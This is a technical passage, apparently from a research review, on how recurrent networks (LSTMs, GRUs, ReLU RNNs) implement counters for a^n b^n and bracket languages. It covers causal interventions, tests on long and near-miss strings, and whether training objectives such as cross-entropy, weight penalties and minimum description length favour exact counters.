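The plot should show the cell state c, not the hidden state h. The LSTM applies a tanh to c when computing h, so a counter with steps of one looks flat in h after the first few symbols. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that the hidden state in its a^n b^n experiments saturated before the count was complete. The output gate can also keep the count out of h, as it does during the a's in the hand-built network. For brackets, the best string to plot switches between opening and closing several times, at different depths.

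Fitting each entry of c to the true count by regression then gives the plot a scale, but a high R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) is only weak evidence that the entry counts correctly. For example, on a^50 b^50, the counter with steps of +0.99 and −0.98 has an R² of about 0.9999, but under the half-step rule it rejects this string and accepts the one with an extra b.

It is more informative to fit the update itself:

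```
c_t  =  f · c_{t−1}  +  s(x_t)
```

Here f is one number for the whole fit, and s has one value for each symbol. The fitted f measures the leak, and the difference in size between s(a) and s(b) measures the step mismatch. Together they predict where the counter should first fail, which can be tested on longer strings. If one f and one step per symbol do not fit well, the gates must be responding to something besides the current symbol.

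### Count, length and the gates

Units that track length need a separate check, because the depth, the length and the number of opening brackets are all equal on a run of opening brackets. Comparing strings of the same length separates depth from length. For example, `((((((` and `()()()` both have six symbols, but their depths are 6 and 0. This comparison cannot separate depth from the number of opening brackets, because at a fixed length each determines the other. That requires strings of different lengths, such as `((((((` and `((()))((()))`, which both have six opening brackets but have depths of 6 and 0.

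One regression on two variables, the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, makes all three distinctions:

| What the unit tracks | Weight on opening brackets | Weight on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| depth | s | −s |
| length | s | s |
| opening brackets only | s | 0 |

The same regression works on a^n b^n, as long as the data include the b's. A negative s is fine, since a counter can run downwards. In cybertronai's re-run, one cell of a two-cell a^n b^n network was the counter and the other was its mirror image.

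The gates explain why the steps have the sizes they do. A plot of the forget gate is almost useless at the precision that matters, because 0.999 and 0.9999 look the same on it, although a counter reaches about three times as far with the second value. Plotting 1 − f on a logarithmic scale shows the difference. The change in the cell state at each step also splits exactly into two parts:

```
c_t − c_{t−1}  =  (f_t − 1) · c_{t−1}  +  i_t · g_t
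                       leak                 step
```

It helps to compute both parts separately for small and large counts. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* explains that a saturated hidden state keeps the gates stable, which keeps the updates consistent. Near a count of zero the hidden state is not saturated, so the gates may take different values. On a^n b^n this affects only a few symbols at the start and end. A shallow bracket string can spend most of its length at depths of 0, 1 and 2, so a network that counts in equal steps on a^n b^n may still count in unequal steps on brackets.

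### Removing the unit and shifting its value

A unit can look like a counter in all the measurements so far even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses it, we have to change the unit's value while the network runs and check whether the output changes.

The hand-built network for a^n b^n shows what to look for, since its counter is known to be the third entry of the cell state. After aaab this entry is 2, and the network should predict the end of the string after two more b's. Changes at this point have the following effects:

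| Change after aaab | When the network predicts the end |
|---|---|
| none | after 2 more b's |
| add 3 to the counter | after 5 more b's |
| subtract 1 from the counter | after 1 more b |
| hold the counter at 0 | at once, and after every further b |
| hold the counter at 10 | never |
| set the hidden state to zero once | falsely at once, then correctly after 2 more b's |

Researchers usually remove a unit by holding it at zero. This is misleading for a counter, because a count of zero means that nothing is open, so the network ends every string too early. If they instead hold the unit at its average value, which is also common, the network may never end a string. Either result shows that the unit matters, but not that it counts, since removing a unit that records only whether the b's have begun could also ruin the output.

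If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit may be irrelevant, or another unit may hold a second copy of the count. Mirror-image cells like those in the 2026 re-run could hold such a copy. Removing all the candidate units together avoids this problem.

Shifting the unit's value is the more specific test. The experimenter adds k times the fitted step size to the value, then feeds the network closing symbols until it predicts the end. If the unit is the counter, the end should come k symbols later, or earlier by the same amount if k is negative, wherever in the string the shift is made. A unit that records only the phase of the string cannot produce this one-for-one change.

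The last row of the table shows why the shift must go into the cell state. In the hand-built network, changing the hidden state affects only one prediction, and the true count returns at the next step. In a trained LSTM, the hidden state also feeds the next step's gates. The experimenter should therefore recompute the hidden state from the shifted cell state before the next step, or the gates will still respond to the old count.

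Two controls strengthen the result. Shifting a unit that tracks length should not change where the network predicts the end of the string. In a Shuffle-k network, shifting the counter for square brackets by 2 should allow two more closing square brackets without changing the number of closing round brackets allowed.

### Swapping counts between strings

Grant and colleagues ran causal tests of number variables in GRUs and LSTMs. In the task, the network reads a number of "demonstration" symbols and then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of "response" symbols followed by an end marker. The numbers run from 1 to 20, but training left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The main version, called Multi-Object, uses three kinds of demonstration symbol, which all count equally. They trained five networks for each condition and analysed them once they were more than 99% accurate.

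Two programs could describe the networks. The up-down program keeps one count, which rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and uses a second variable to track which of these phases it is in. The up-up program counts demonstration and response symbols separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs can produce the same behavior, so only a change to the internal state can show which one describes the networks better.

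For this they used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a variable spread over many units:

1. Run the network on two strings and stop at a random step in each. For an LSTM, join h and c into one vector.
2. Rotate both vectors with a matrix that the method learns, so that some of the new coordinates should hold the count.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source string's vector into the target string's, and rotate back.
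4. Let the network continue on the target string, and check whether it now produces the number of response symbols that the program predicts for the copied count.

For example, if the target string has three responses left and the source count is seven, the network should produce seven more responses and then the end marker. The method learns its rotation from 10,000 such swaps, and the score is the fraction of new swaps after which the network gets every remaining symbol right.

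On the Multi-Object task, both GRUs and LSTMs matched the up-down program better. So part of their state works like the counter machine's single counter, and moving that part from one string to another transfers the count too.

The same study shows that a plot is not enough to identify the counter. In an LSTM with 20 dimensions, two neurons visibly followed the count. When Grant and colleagues copied both neurons' values from one string to another, only 39.9% of the trials produced the correct output, and the errors followed no regular pattern such as being off by one. When they instead copied the value along a single learned direction across the network's units, 82.6% were correct. They translated this direction back into the original units and found that many units contributed to both the count and the phase.

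The 39.9% score may be low because the neuron swap left the cell state unchanged. Grant and colleagues describe the swap as a change to the hidden state vector h, whereas their alignment search also covers the cell state c. If the swap changed only h, the old count remained in c, and even a network with a perfect counter unit would be expected to score low. The result is still a good reason to distrust a correlation in h, but it is weaker evidence against single counter units in c.

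The learned variable also behaves only roughly like an integer. In the 20-dimensional LSTM, it moves in roughly equal steps during the demonstration, takes one more step at the trigger and jumps back two at the first response. In a 128-dimensional GRU, swaps failed more often for larger counts and for counts further apart. Grant and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause, since a network passes through the small numbers every time it counts to a large one and so sees them more often.

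A more flexible search can match a network to more than one program. In a version of the task where demonstration and response use the same symbol, rotations gave low scores for the GRUs. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map, the scores rose above 95% for both the up-down and up-up programs. The two are easy to confuse because the up-down program's single count is the difference between the up-up program's two counts. A high score with such a map shows that one can control the network through the count, but not which of the two programs the network runs.

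### What carries over to a^n b^n and brackets

With only one kind of demonstration symbol, the task is a^n b^n with a marker in the middle, so the method applies to a^n b^n almost unchanged. However, the counts are small, and a counter with a forget gate of 0.999 is still correct at n = 20, so these experiments locate the count without testing whether it is exact.

The networks were also larger than those of Suzgun and colleagues, who used at most eight units. Grant and colleagues found that wider GRUs had higher alignment scores, possibly because more dimensions leave room to keep the count separate from other variables. A one-unit LSTM has no direction to search for, but in a wider network it makes sense to shift a single candidate unit first and search for a direction if that fails.

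For brackets, the additive update gives a depth direction without any search. Half the difference between the average change that an opening bracket makes to the whole cell state c and the average change that a closing bracket makes is a vector for one level of depth. Taking the difference cancels any unit that tracks length, because both kinds of bracket change it by the same amount. Adding k times this vector to c shifts every copy of the count together.

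Bracket strings also require the network to keep its count through repeated rises and falls, whereas the count in Grant and colleagues' task changes direction only once. If the experimenter adds 2 to the network's stored depth early in a Dyck-1 string, the network should still allow exactly two extra closing brackets at the end, however many times the depth has risen and fallen in between.

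## Testing the counter on longer, deeper and near-miss strings

After finding the unit that carries the count, an experimenter can test how exact the count is with longer, deeper and near-miss strings. Each kind of string tests the counter in a different way, so a network can do well on one and fail on another.

### From 100 symbols to 1,000

El-Naggar and colleagues reused the Dyck-1 set-up of Suzgun and colleagues, in which the network predicts after every bracket which symbols may come next, and added much longer test strings. Each network had a single recurrent unit and trained on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. El-Naggar and colleagues trained ten LSTMs and ten GRUs for 30 epochs and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. They also trained thirty ReLU networks but kept only the ten best, because many never learned the language, so the reported ReLU results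 are better than they would be for all thirty.

| Test | LSTM | ReLU | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 symbols, strings right | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 52 to 100 symbols, strings right | 100% (99.8 to 100) | 74.2% (33.5 to 100) | 92.5% (90.7 to 95.6) |
| 1,000 symbols, strings right | 0% | 4% for one network, 0% for the rest | 0% |
| 1,000 symbols, position of first error | 917 (802 to 946) | 872 (lowest 543) | 473 (435 to 545) |

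Except in the third row, the figures are means over ten networks, with the range in brackets. The ReLU mean of 872 is unreliable because El-Naggar and colleagues list no point of failure for the best ReLU network, even though it got only four of the 100 long strings right.

On Dyck-1, the correct output changes only when the depth moves between 0 and 1. Deep inside a string, the count can be off by twenty, and the error affects the output only when the depth gets close to zero again. A network that makes its first output error at position 917 may therefore have miscounted earlier.

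A leak can explain both the LSTMs' perfect score at 100 symbols and their complete failure at 1,000. The error from a leak grows with the bracket depth summed over the string. This sum is at most 2,500 in a string of 100 symbols but can reach 250,000, a hundred times as much, in one of 1,000. With a forget gate of 0.9998, the error stays just under half a step on every string of up to 100 symbols, so the network makes no mistakes. On 500 nested pairs, the same counter reaches zero about 45 brackets too early.

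### How well the validation loss predicts failure

Testing on very long strings is slow, so El-Naggar and colleagues checked whether the loss on shorter strings predicts where a network will fail. For each type of cell, they took the ten runs after epochs 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, which gave 60 networks. They fitted a line relating the negative logarithm of the loss to the position of the first error on the 1,000-symbol strings. The table gives the R² of each fit.

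| Loss measured on | LSTM | ReLU | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training strings | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| Validation strings | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Strings of 52 to 100 symbols | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

For LSTMs, the validation loss accounts for about half of the variation in when they fail, and models with a lower loss tend to fail later. R² does not show the direction of a relationship, and for the GRUs a higher loss goes with a later failure. A few GRUs with a high loss lasted unusually long, which made the overall correlation negative.

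Even for LSTMs, the fit probably overstates how useful the loss is for choosing between finished networks. The 60 networks are snapshots of only ten runs, and some had trained for a single epoch, so part of the correlation only reflects the difference between barely trained networks and trained ones. Many LSTMs also failed with 20% to 25% of the string left.

El-Naggar and colleagues also trained some networks for 100 epochs but saw no additional benefit. The LSTMs' loss kept falling, but more and more slowly. In what they call a cursory inspection, they found only a few networks in which any activation function saturated. No LSTM in any of their experiments got a 1,000-symbol string right.

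### Repeated peaks of a chosen depth

Random long strings vary in both length and depth. To separate the two, El-Naggar and colleagues built strings of exactly 2,000 symbols that repeat one pattern, j opening brackets followed by j closing ones. They used ten values of j, from 10 to 1,000, and called the strings the Zigzag Set. The strings range from a hundred peaks of depth 10 to a single peak of depth 1,000.

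They looked most closely at j = 500, where closing begins after position 500 and the depth first returns to zero at position 1,000. Each type of cell failed in a different place:

| Cell | Where most first errors fell | What the count did |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | shortly before position 1,000 | reached zero too early |
| ReLU | at position 1,000, with some earlier | usually stayed above zero too long |
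| GRU | soon after position 500 | fell much faster than it had risen |

If the count reaches zero too early, the network predicts that the string may end while brackets are still open. If the count stays too high, the predictions are correct until position 1,000, where the network fails to predict that the string may end.

El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that the LSTM subtracts more for a closing bracket than it adds for an opening one. The two step sizes may differ, but a leak would have the same effect. At a count of 300, a forget gate of 0.9999 removes 0.03 at every symbol, so an opening bracket adds 0.97 and a closing one removes 1.03.

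Changing j separates the two faults. A string of L symbols contains L/2j peaks, and the leak removes about j²(1 − f) steps over each one. The total errors are therefore roughly

```
leak:             (L/2j) · j²(1 − f)   =   jL(1 − f)/2
step mismatch:    (L/2) · (closing step − opening step)
```

For strings of a fixed length, the leak error is proportional to the depth of the peaks, while the mismatch error does not depend on depth. El-Naggar and colleagues found that LSTMs did better on strings with smaller j. This result is consistent with a leak and is evidence against step mismatch as the main fault.

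The next table gives the position of the first wrong output for each of three faulty LSTM counters, calculated from the update equation. It assumes that the network treats any value below half a step as empty.

| j | f = 0.9999 | f = 0.99999 | Closing step 0.12% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,059 | no error | 839 |
| 50 | 299 | no error | 899 |
| 100 | 199 | 1,199 | 999 |
| 200 | 396 | 799 | 1,199 |
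| 500 | 976 | 998 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 1,909 | 1,990 | 1,999 |

At j = 500, all three counters fail just before position 1,000, so the fault can't be identified from this string alone. Over the whole range of j, the counter with f = 0.99999 gets the shallow strings completely right and fails on the deep ones. The counter with the step mismatch fails at every depth, at the first return to zero after its error exceeds half a step.

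The raw position of the first error is misleading for deep strings. With f = 0.9999, the first error comes at position 199 when j = 100 and at 1,909 when j = 1,000, but only because the deeper string takes longer to return to zero. The distance from the error to the end of the peak is more informative. It is 1 symbol for j = 100, 24 for j = 500 and 91 for j = 1,000. When the error falls in the first peak, dividing this distance by j² also estimates the leak, 1 − f. For j = 500, 24/250,000 is about 0.0001, which is correct.

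El-Naggar and colleagues expected depth not to matter for ReLU networks, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect the total in a linear counter. This holds if the closing step is too small, since the surplus carries over from one peak to the next. If the closing step is too large, the unit reaches its floor of zero early and stays there until the next opening bracket, which removes the error. A unit whose closing step is 0.12% too large makes no mistakes on peaks of 400 but fails on peaks of 500. It can therefore look like a leaky LSTM when the experimenter varies j.

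One ReLU network did better than every LSTM on the 1,000-symbol strings, although ReLU networks did worse on average. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that training occasionally produces good weights because a ReLU counter needs no saturated activation function. But exact counting is not easy to learn even without saturation. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) reports that linear recurrent networks came closer to the exact conditions for counting when they trained on longer strings, but did not fully meet them.

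The GRU's early failure follows from its single update gate. When the state is 0.9 and the candidate is +1 or −1, a closing bracket subtracts nineteen times as much as an opening bracket adds. With the gate fixed at 0.99, the state would return to zero at position 569, and with the gate fixed at 0.999, at position 832. But a GRU with a fixed gate of 0.99 handles only seven nested pairs. The trained GRUs made no errors on strings of up to 50 symbols, so their gate or candidate probably varied with the state.

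*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses a related test in which some brackets stay open while the rest of the string repeats peaks of depth n. Its language has 30 types of bracket and a maximum depth of five, so a finite automaton can recognise it. This pattern would also test a counter well, because the network has to hold a count for a long time. With f = 0.9999, the count for two brackets that stay open for 2,000 symbols shrinks by 0.36 of a step. For three brackets it shrinks by 0.54, which is enough to cause an error. A step mismatch, by contrast, produces the same error however many brackets stay open.

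### Near-miss strings and a network without a trained counter

All the test strings of El-Naggar and colleagues were valid, so their networks never met a closing bracket with nothing to close. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, instead trained networks to accept or reject whole strings. They varied how closely the invalid strings resembled valid ones:

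- Random strings have no particular relation to a valid string.
- Edited strings are valid strings with changes to up to a quarter of their length.
- Near-miss strings keep the structure of the language but break its counts, as in a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n.

The edited strings can differ from valid ones more than the term "near-miss" implies, since a string of 400 symbols may have up to 100 edits.

The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. For a^n b^n c^n, n was at most 13 in training and ranged from 14 to 166 in the test. For each kind of invalid string, Dave and colleagues trained ten LSTMs with six units each. As a baseline, they trained only the output layer of LSTMs whose recurrent cells were frozen at random weights, so these networks could not learn a counter.

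Dave and colleagues ran the same test on second-order RNNs, whose weights multiply each input symbol by the previous state. They consider these networks good at approximating finite-state machines but say the networks lack a mechanism for counting. The table gives mean accuracies on a^n b^n c^n in percent, with standard deviations.

| Invalid strings | Trained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Frozen LSTM | Trained second-order RNN |
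|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 ± 0.3 | 99.9 | 93.1 ± 2.5 | 99.3 ± 0.5 |
| Edited | 90.2 ± 15.3 | 98.1 | 78.6 ± 1.5 | 97.3 ± 0.4 |
| Near-miss | 74.4 ± 13.2 | 87.5 | 74.5 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 3.3 |

A model can score 93% on tests with random invalid strings without any trained memory. The average trained LSTM does no better than a frozen one when the invalid strings are near misses.

Another of their experiments suggests that an LSTM can score near 75% without even partial counting. For a^n b^n c^n d^n, they froze LSTMs with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, which scored 74.4% on near-miss strings. Weights this small keep the forget gate near one half, so the cell state loses about half of its old content at every symbol and has almost none of it left after thirty symbols. In a valid string of more than about 120 symbols, the last thirty are all d's. The frozen network must therefore give the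 same answer to nearly all long valid strings and to any invalid string with the same ending, such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n d^n.

The frozen networks must have scored above 50% by rejecting invalid strings that end differently from valid ones. The test set was probably half valid, because transformers that learned nothing scored 50% on it. A network that accepts every valid string and rejects half of the invalid ones would then score 75%, very close to the frozen LSTMs' results. If this is right, about half of the near-miss strings could be recognised from their last few symbols.

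The best of the trained LSTMs reached 87.5%, so training helped some networks. But the best second-order RNN, which supposedly cannot count, reached 86.4%. Even the best LSTM score is therefore weak evidence of a counter.

Dave and colleagues argue that most earlier studies of counter languages overlooked how similar the invalid strings were to the valid ones. This is a serious objection to any claim that rests on a network accepting valid strings and rejecting random ones. It doesn't apply to the experiments of Gers and colleagues or Suzgun and colleagues, because set prediction requires a network to identify exactly where a string may end, or to the 2018 test by Weiss and colleagues, which already used near-miss strings.

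Butoi and colleagues found a similar weakness in tasks beyond counting. In their Binary Addition language, each string contains a sum and its result. The simple RNN and the LSTM misclassified only invalid strings that had the right format but the wrong arithmetic. Both reached a best accuracy of 92%, so a model could score well without learning to add reliably.

### Does the tanh hide the count?

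Dave and colleagues blame part of the failure on the tanh between the cell state and the output layer. At large counts, one more step barely changes what the output layer reads:

| Change in count | Change in tanh |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.0006 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00000003 |

The hidden-state values for counts of 9 and 10 are both close to 1, and the difference between them is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent reliably there, so an output layer that receives only the hidden state cannot distinguish the two counts.

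To accept or reject a string, though, it only has to distinguish 0 from −1 and +1. After a string with one symbol too many or too few, an exact counter is at −1 or +1, and the tanh maps these to −0.76 and +0.76, well away from 0.

A single counter still isn't enough, because Dave and colleagues used a linear output layer, which cannot accept 0 while rejecting the values on both sides of it. Two copies of the count solve this problem if the network shifts one up by half a step and the other down by half a step:

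```
s(c) = tanh(c + 0.5) − tanh(c − 0.5)

s(0) = 0.92        s(1) = s(−1) = 0.44
```

A threshold of 0.7 separates a valid string from a near miss. For a^n b^n c^n, the network needs a pair of units for each of its two comparisons, which takes four of its six units.

Suppose the counter that checks the b's against the a's has a forget gate of 0.999, so its count leaks slightly at each step. At n = 13, the longest case in training, it ends only 0.17 steps below zero, so the network can separate valid strings from near misses. At n = 166, it ends 23.4 steps below zero for a valid string and about 22.4 steps below for a string with one b fewer. The tanh of both values rounds to −1, so the output layer cannot separate the two strings. The leak causes the original error, but the tanh prevents the output layer from correcting for it.

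### Unstable training and collapsing counts

Dave and colleagues report that trained LSTMs vary much more between runs than frozen ones. With edited strings, the standard deviation on a^n b^n c^n is 15.3 for trained networks and 1.5 for frozen ones. They attribute the greater variation to counters in the cell state that do not align with the hidden state used for classification.

The spread alone cannot establish that cause. Six networks at 85% and four at 58% would have almost the same mean and standard deviation as the trained LSTMs had on near-miss strings. Some runs may have learned a better rule than others, with or without a counter. On random invalid strings, the trained LSTMs varied less than the frozen ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 against 2.5.

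Changing the starting weights did not solve the problem. On a^n b^n c^n d^n with near-miss strings, three other ways of drawing the starting weights gave mean accuracies of 67.9% to 79.3%, and the best network reached 87.0%. With standard deviations of 10 to 14 points, the data do not show that any one method is better than another.

Their plots of the cell state are more direct evidence. On Dyck-1, one LSTM's cell-state value moved steadily in one direction as opening brackets arrived, like a counter. But when a closing bracket arrived, the count collapsed, and the cell state and hidden state began to follow each other closely. Unlike a small leak, which causes errors only on longer or deeper strings, losing the count at the first closing bracket makes a network fail even on `(())`.

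The accuracy at different lengths also suggests that many of these networks never had a working counter. Dave and colleagues report in an appendix that accuracy stayed about the same from 41 to 500 symbols. They take this as a sign of generalisation, but steady accuracy well below 100% suggests a rule that ignores part of the count, as it did for the simple RNN on Bucket Sort.

These collapsing counts are compatible with the bracket counters that Suzgun and colleagues and El-Naggar and colleagues found, because the networks were trained differently. The networks in those two studies received the correct set of next symbols after every bracket, while those of Dave and colleagues received one label per string. Butoi and colleagues note that a single label provides a gradient only from the last time step, which makes recurrent networks harder to train. The optimisers also differed, so the experiments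 do not show how much the labels alone contributed to the different results.

### What later tests add

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the single-unit experiment in 2025 or 2026. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) still relies on the results of Weiss, Suzgun, El-Naggar and their colleagues to describe how well LSTMs count on longer strings.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different set of fifteen tasks, comparing several kinds of network on test strings of up to 500 symbols. Of the 19 LSTM runs that fit strings of the training lengths, 12 also worked on longer strings, and all 12 were on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve. Most of the other tasks require more than counting, so this is only indirect evidence about counters.

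The choice of test strings can still hide an inexact counter. Abudy and colleagues test a^n b^n on every n up to 1,000 beyond the largest value in training. If that value is 20, a counter with steps of exactly 1 passes under the half-step rule only if its leak is below about 5 in ten million. Their Dyck-1 test also covers every string in its range, but only up to 10 symbols, while training strings can have up to 200. A counter with a forget gate of 0.98 would correctly identify where every string in that test ends, but would fail on six nested pairs.

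## Whether training can reach an exact counter

Trained counters usually come close to exact counting without reaching it, and there are two broad explanations. The weights that count exactly may not give the lowest training loss, in which case training favors other weights. Or the gradient may point roughly toward the exact weights but become too small for training to reach them. These explanations are hard to separate in an LSTM, so it helps to begin with a cell that has no gates and stores a single number.

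### Two conditions for a linear cell

A linear cell multiplies its old value by a fixed weight U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* proves that such a cell ends at zero on exactly the strings with equally many opening and closing brackets, in any order, if and only if

```
U = 1     and     a = −b
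```

The first condition rules out leak and the second rules out step mismatch. Three short strings show why both are necessary:

- `()` must end at zero, so b + Ua = 0 and b = −Ua.
- `(())` must also end at zero. With b = −Ua, its final value is Ua(U² − 1), so U is 1 or −1. (Neither a nor b can be zero, because a single bracket is unbalanced.)
- `((` must not end at zero. Its value is a(1 + U), which excludes U = −1.

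In the doctoral thesis *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) compared two ways of training networks to classify strings by whether they contain more opening than closing brackets. One passes the cell's value through a sigmoid and uses cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The other clips the value to the range from 0 to 1 and uses squared error as the loss. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs on strings of 50 symbols, where guessing would score 50%.

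| Longest training string | Sigmoid, random start | Clipped, random start | Sigmoid, exact start | Clipped, exact start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 82.9% | 92.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 92.7% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 100% |

With the sigmoid, networks that started with the exact weights moved away from them and ended up about as good as networks that started at random. El-Naggar attributes this to the fact that a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the loss is never zero and the weights keep moving. This network also has no output bias, so an exact counter gives a balanced string the value 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5, although the target is 0. Making the closing step slightly too large pushes balanced strings below zero and lowers the loss on them. The trained networks did have larger closing steps than opening ones on average, and the asymmetry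 disappeared when "equal" became a third answer with its own output.

Clipping removes the problem, because an exact counter with steps of one then has zero loss and training doesn't change it. But inexact counters can have zero loss too. With steps of +2 and −2.1, the cell is above 1 on every training string with more opening than closing brackets and at or below 0 on all the others, so training doesn't change it either. That cell also gets every string of 50 symbols right and first fails at 74 symbols.

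### ReLU cells and the lowest loss

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to a single ReLU unit. The unit's value cannot go below zero, so it stays at zero when a closing bracket has nothing to close. The unit counts exactly if and only if a = −b, a > 0 and U = 1.

The argument for U = 1 uses strings of growing depth. The unit must be at zero after n opening and n closing brackets for every n, which fails for large n if U is above 1. It must also be above zero after n opening and n − 1 closing brackets. This fails for large n if U is below 1, because the effect of the opening brackets fades while the closing ones drive the value down.

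They then varied the weights around those of an exact counter, with U between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and a between 0.98 and 1.02. The exact weights did best on strings of 1,000 symbols, but neither the cross-entropy nor the squared error was lowest at those weights.

The output layer explains much of this. It has a bias of −0.5, so with an output weight of 1 the exact counter gives a probability of 0.62 that a closing bracket is allowed at depth 1, and 0.38 at depth 0. Both are on the right side of 0.5 but far from the targets of 1 and 0. Only 5.5% of the positions in the training strings have a depth of 0. At nearly all the others, a count that is too high brings the output closer to its target. The trained networks deviated in this direction, as U tended to be too large, and so did the opening step relative to the closing one.

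A sharper output layer would reduce the conflict. Multiplying its weight and bias by ten raises 0.62 to 0.993, which leaves little to gain from a distorted count. The size of the conflict between minimizing the loss and counting exactly in this set-up therefore depends on the output layer, which training adjusts at the same time as the counter.

The next table shows how the trained networks did on Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols. It covers only runs in which the loss fell substantially.

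| Start and loss | Runs kept | Strings right, mean (range) | Mean position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, squared error | 12 of 35 | 0.4% (0 to 4) | 846 |
| Random, cross-entropy | 6 of 10 | 8.3% (0 to 50) | 848 |
| Exact, squared error | 10 of 10 | 1.2% (0 to 8) | 905 |
| Exact, cross-entropy | 10 of 10 | 2.9% (0 to 29) | 844 |
| Exact, no training | | 100% | no error |

Training therefore makes a perfect counter inexact in these networks, at least on long strings. A ReLU counter has nothing to saturate, so a lack of pressure to saturate cannot be the cause.

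### The best of 3,360 LSTM configurations

Nobody has an equally short list of necessary and sufficient conditions for the LSTM, so Lan and colleagues compared their hand-built network for a^n b^n with trained networks of the same size (three hidden units and a linear output layer). They tried 3,360 configurations, combining four training-set sizes, two weight initialization methods, seven weight-penalty settings, four dropout rates, three early-stopping rules and five random seeds. Training ran for up to 20,000 epochs.

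The network with the lowest validation loss was trained on 950 strings with n up to 21, using early stopping but no dropout or weight penalty. It handled every string up to n = 72, but for larger n it began to accept a^n b^(n−1).

On strings with n from 1 to 1,500, the trained network got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. If it failed on every string from n = 73, it got only 4.8% of whole strings right. A network that never predicts the end of a string would get every string wrong but still score 99.87% on predictable symbols, so a score of 77.3% shows that the count goes badly wrong on long strings. A network with a constant forget gate of 0.9999 would first fail at nearly the same n but still score about 91%, so the trained network must have had some further fault.

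Lan and colleagues then compared the networks by training loss. They added two common penalties to the cross-entropy. L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 is the sum of their squares. They multiplied each penalty by 0.1. The fourth row uses description length, explained below. Each figure is the lowest loss they found on a grid of points around the network.

| Training loss | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping |
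|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The exact network and the one that fails at n = 73 have the same plain cross-entropy loss to three digits. The third network has a slightly lower loss than the exact one, but its accuracy is only 65.0%.

A network can reach a lower cross-entropy than the exact hand-built network by matching the frequencies in its 950 strings. The hand-built network predicts another a with probability 0.7, which is correct for the random process but not exactly correct for any finite sample. This overfitting affects the choice between a and b, not the count. A copy of the hand-built network with its 0.7 adjusted to the sample would also have a lower loss and would still count exactly. The cross-entropy row is therefore weak evidence that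 this loss favours bad counters.

The L1 and L2 rows are clearer, although the hand-built network's weights of 127 exaggerate the gap. Replacing 127 with 18, which is still enough to stop the leak, would lower the L1 figure to about 44 and the L2 figure to about 900, both still well above the trained network's. Any penalty on large weights discourages saturated gates.

Near the hand-built network, the point with the lowest L2 loss had an accuracy of 99.87%, which is the accuracy of a network that makes one mistake on every string.

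### Minimum description length

The remaining row comes from the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It prefers the hypothesis H that allows the shortest complete description of the data D:

```
|H|  +  |D:H|
```

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the training data using the network. A symbol to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so |D:H| is the cross-entropy measured in bits. A network that memorises its data has a small |D:H| but a large |H|.

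To measure |H|, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. Every whole number in it becomes a row of 1s, as many as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The row of 1s tells the reader where the number ends. The weight +2/5 takes 13 bits:

```
sign +           1
numerator 2      11 0 10
denominator 5    111 0 101
```

(The formula printed beside their example would put one fewer 1 in front of the 2, a difference of a single bit.)

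By this measure, a weight of 127 is simpler than one of 0.372, because 127/1 takes 19 bits to encode and 93/250 takes 33. L1 and L2 penalties are much larger for 127. Lan and colleagues distrust penalties on weight size because a very small number with many digits can hold a lot of memorised information.

The hand-built network's description is nearly 2,000 bits shorter than the trained one's, almost entirely because its weights are simpler. It was also the best network on the grid of points around it. Lan and colleagues conclude that trained networks fail to reach exact solutions because of the training objective, not because of chance in one training run, and that more data or a wider search over settings would not fix the problem.

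### How far the objective is to blame

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search the whole space of 108 weights and biases. Each of their grids covers only a two-dimensional slice of it, along two random directions. The rest of the space might contain a perfect counter with small weights, or a bad counter with an even shorter description.

The grid test around the hand-built network is also easy to pass under MDL. A step in a random direction turns whole numbers such as 127 into long fractions, which lengthens the description whether or not the network still counts. Hand-picked weights would often pass it even in a network that counts badly.

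The direct comparison between the two networks is better evidence, but it depends on how the weights are encoded. Lan and colleagues rounded the trained weights to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000. The gap between the networks is about 18 bits per weight, and coarser rounding could remove much of it, perhaps without changing the predictions on short strings. A fair comparison would use the shortest version of the trained network that still fits the data equally well.

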